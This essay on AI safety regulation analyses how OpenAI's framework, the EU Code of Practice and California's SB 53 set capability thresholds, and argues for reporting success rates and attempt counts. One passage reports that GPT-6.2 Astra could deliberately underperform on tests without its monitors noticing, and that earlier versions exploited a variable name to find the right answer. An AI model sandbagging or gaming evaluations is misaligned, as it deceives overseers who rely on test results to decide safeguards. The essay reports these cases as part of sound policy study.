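The ratings from such tests affect which safeguards a model needs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement in November, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it. The framework requires stronger security for models rated High.

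### Who chooses under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold doesn't measure what the model can do or how often it can do it.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. They must also justify their choices and leave a safety margin, for example in case their tests failed to bring out everything the model could do.

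So the company chooses the success threshold. It also chooses the number of attempts, although it has to meet the Code's standard for elicitation. If other leading developers routinely gave a model ten attempts at a task, a company that gave it only one might have trouble showing that its elicitation was state of the art. The standard could become stricter as testing improves, without any regulator setting a minimum number of attempts.

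The word "measurable" gives the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies, grounds to ask how a company measures a tier defined only by what a model "can" do. The company might answer that its tests define the tier, but it would then have to explain how many successes in how many attempts put a model there.

The Code also requires companies to report their test results to the AI Office, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples help show what a test involves, but they are poor evidence of a success rate. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five samples will include no successes. The AI Office would learn more from the number of successes and attempts for each task. The AI Act allows the Office to request further information and, in some circumstances, to evaluate a model itself.

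An evaluation by the AI Office could show that a company's figure is wrong. If a company reported that its model never completes an attack, and the AI Office saw it complete two in 30 attempts, the company would have to explain the difference. But the Code doesn't give the AI Office a reason to say that two in 30 is too many.

### Who chooses in California

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk mainly by the harm a model could materially contribute to in a single incident: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't specify a probability.

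Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. As in the EU, each company sets its own thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both sets of rules, has risk tiers for the four risks that the EU Code names: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, so OpenAI's own capability thresholds underlie its response to both regulators.

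In practice, California's attorney general can mainly hold a large developer to its own framework and statements. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if the developer doesn't follow its framework or makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

Suppose a company's framework promised to count a model as successful if it succeeded in any of five attempts, but the company reported the average success rate instead. A model with a 15% success rate would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but the company would report about 15%. The attorney general could compare the promise with the test records, but would have much less to compare if the framework promised only a "holistic" assessment.

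SB 53 thus gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that names a success rate is easier to catch breaking its promise. The EU Code creates less of this incentive because it asks for measurable tiers, but that depends on the AI Office insisting on them.

### The case for naming the rate

Stating the success rate that counts as "capable" would make results easier to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the components shared by twelve developers' policies. Even if two companies word their thresholds similarly, "can" might mean one success in 30 attempts at one company and an average success rate of 50%, the rate METR uses for its main time horizon, at the other.

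Even one company's results can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI slightly changed its scoring of ExploitBench between the cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to match the benchmark's public leaderboard, and this change raised scores a little. Readers can allow for the change because OpenAI explained it, but they couldn't if OpenAI had published only that Astra "can" exploit the flaws.

The other argument is about accountability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, calls the new version an improvement but concludes that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't say how confident the company has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also raises concerns about the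 capability thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

Neither critic asks for a success rate, but both objections apply to the word "can". A company that hasn't said how often a model must succeed can decide what counts as enough after seeing the results, and a launch date may influence even an honest decision.

### The case against

A company that knows the rule can try to get around it. Suppose a model counts as capable if it succeeds at least once in five attempts, and its true success rate is 12%. It would fail all five attempts 53% of the time. If the company ran the test twice and reported only the run with fewer successes, it would have a 78% chance of reporting none. Companies might also choose harder tasks or give the model less time.

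The model's own behavior may make test results unreliable. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, at least when testers pushed it to evade them. In another test, some earlier versions inferred from a variable's name that only one of five candidate answers was right, which the testers hadn't told them.

But leaving out the success rate doesn't prevent gaming, because a company with no stated rule has even more freedom to pick a convenient result. Concern about gaming is a better reason to fix the number of attempts in advance, report every run and keep the tasks secret. OpenAI already sets its indicative thresholds before testing, which removes some of the temptation.

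False precision is a more serious difficulty. Astra's 78% on finding bugs is 32 of 41 tasks. If those tasks are a fair sample of such bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so the test couldn't show whether Astra met a threshold of 80%. Readers might also assume that somebody had calculated how much risk a precise number represents, when the number may have come from a survey of 14 people. Still, a company can report the uncertainty along with the rate, whereas saying only that a model "can" find bugs hides the uncertainty and is no more precise.

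The companies could also say that capability thresholds are meant to describe harm, and that test scores are only evidence about it. This seems right. If OpenAI had written "36.4% on TroubleshootingBench" into its framework, the threshold would soon have lost its purpose, because OpenAI now thinks the test may be getting too easy for its models and is considering retiring it. Anthropic had a similar problem when its five tasks became outdated but stayed in its policy. A success rate on one test also doesn't account for how many people will try, which affects the expected harm.

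A policy that defines a capability by the harm it could cause can also specify how often a model must succeed to count as having it. For writing a zero-day exploit, the policy could count one verified success as enough, because an attacker can retry and reuse the result. For replacing a research engineer, it could require success on most tasks at a stated cost, including the cost of checking. The system card would then report the test, the number of attempts and the number of successes. The company could replace an outdated test without changing its standard for calling a model capable.

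### A reporting standard

The closest thing to a proposal for standard wording covers test reports, not the policies themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) lists what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological evaluations, including how it elicited the model's abilities, a summary statistic such as the mean or maximum, the uncertainty of that statistic, and how many times it ran the test.

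If OpenAI had applied these requirements to CyScenarioBench, readers would know how many attempts Astra made at the nine challenges it solved, and whether it usually needed one or many. They could also estimate how Astra would do under another company's rule, so there would be less need for every company to use the same one.

STREAM is a reporting standard, so it does not set the success rate that should trigger safeguards. Under both the EU Code and SB 53, the company chooses that rate, but a regulator with the full counts could see what the company chose and work out whether one more attempt or a stricter rule would have changed the verdict.
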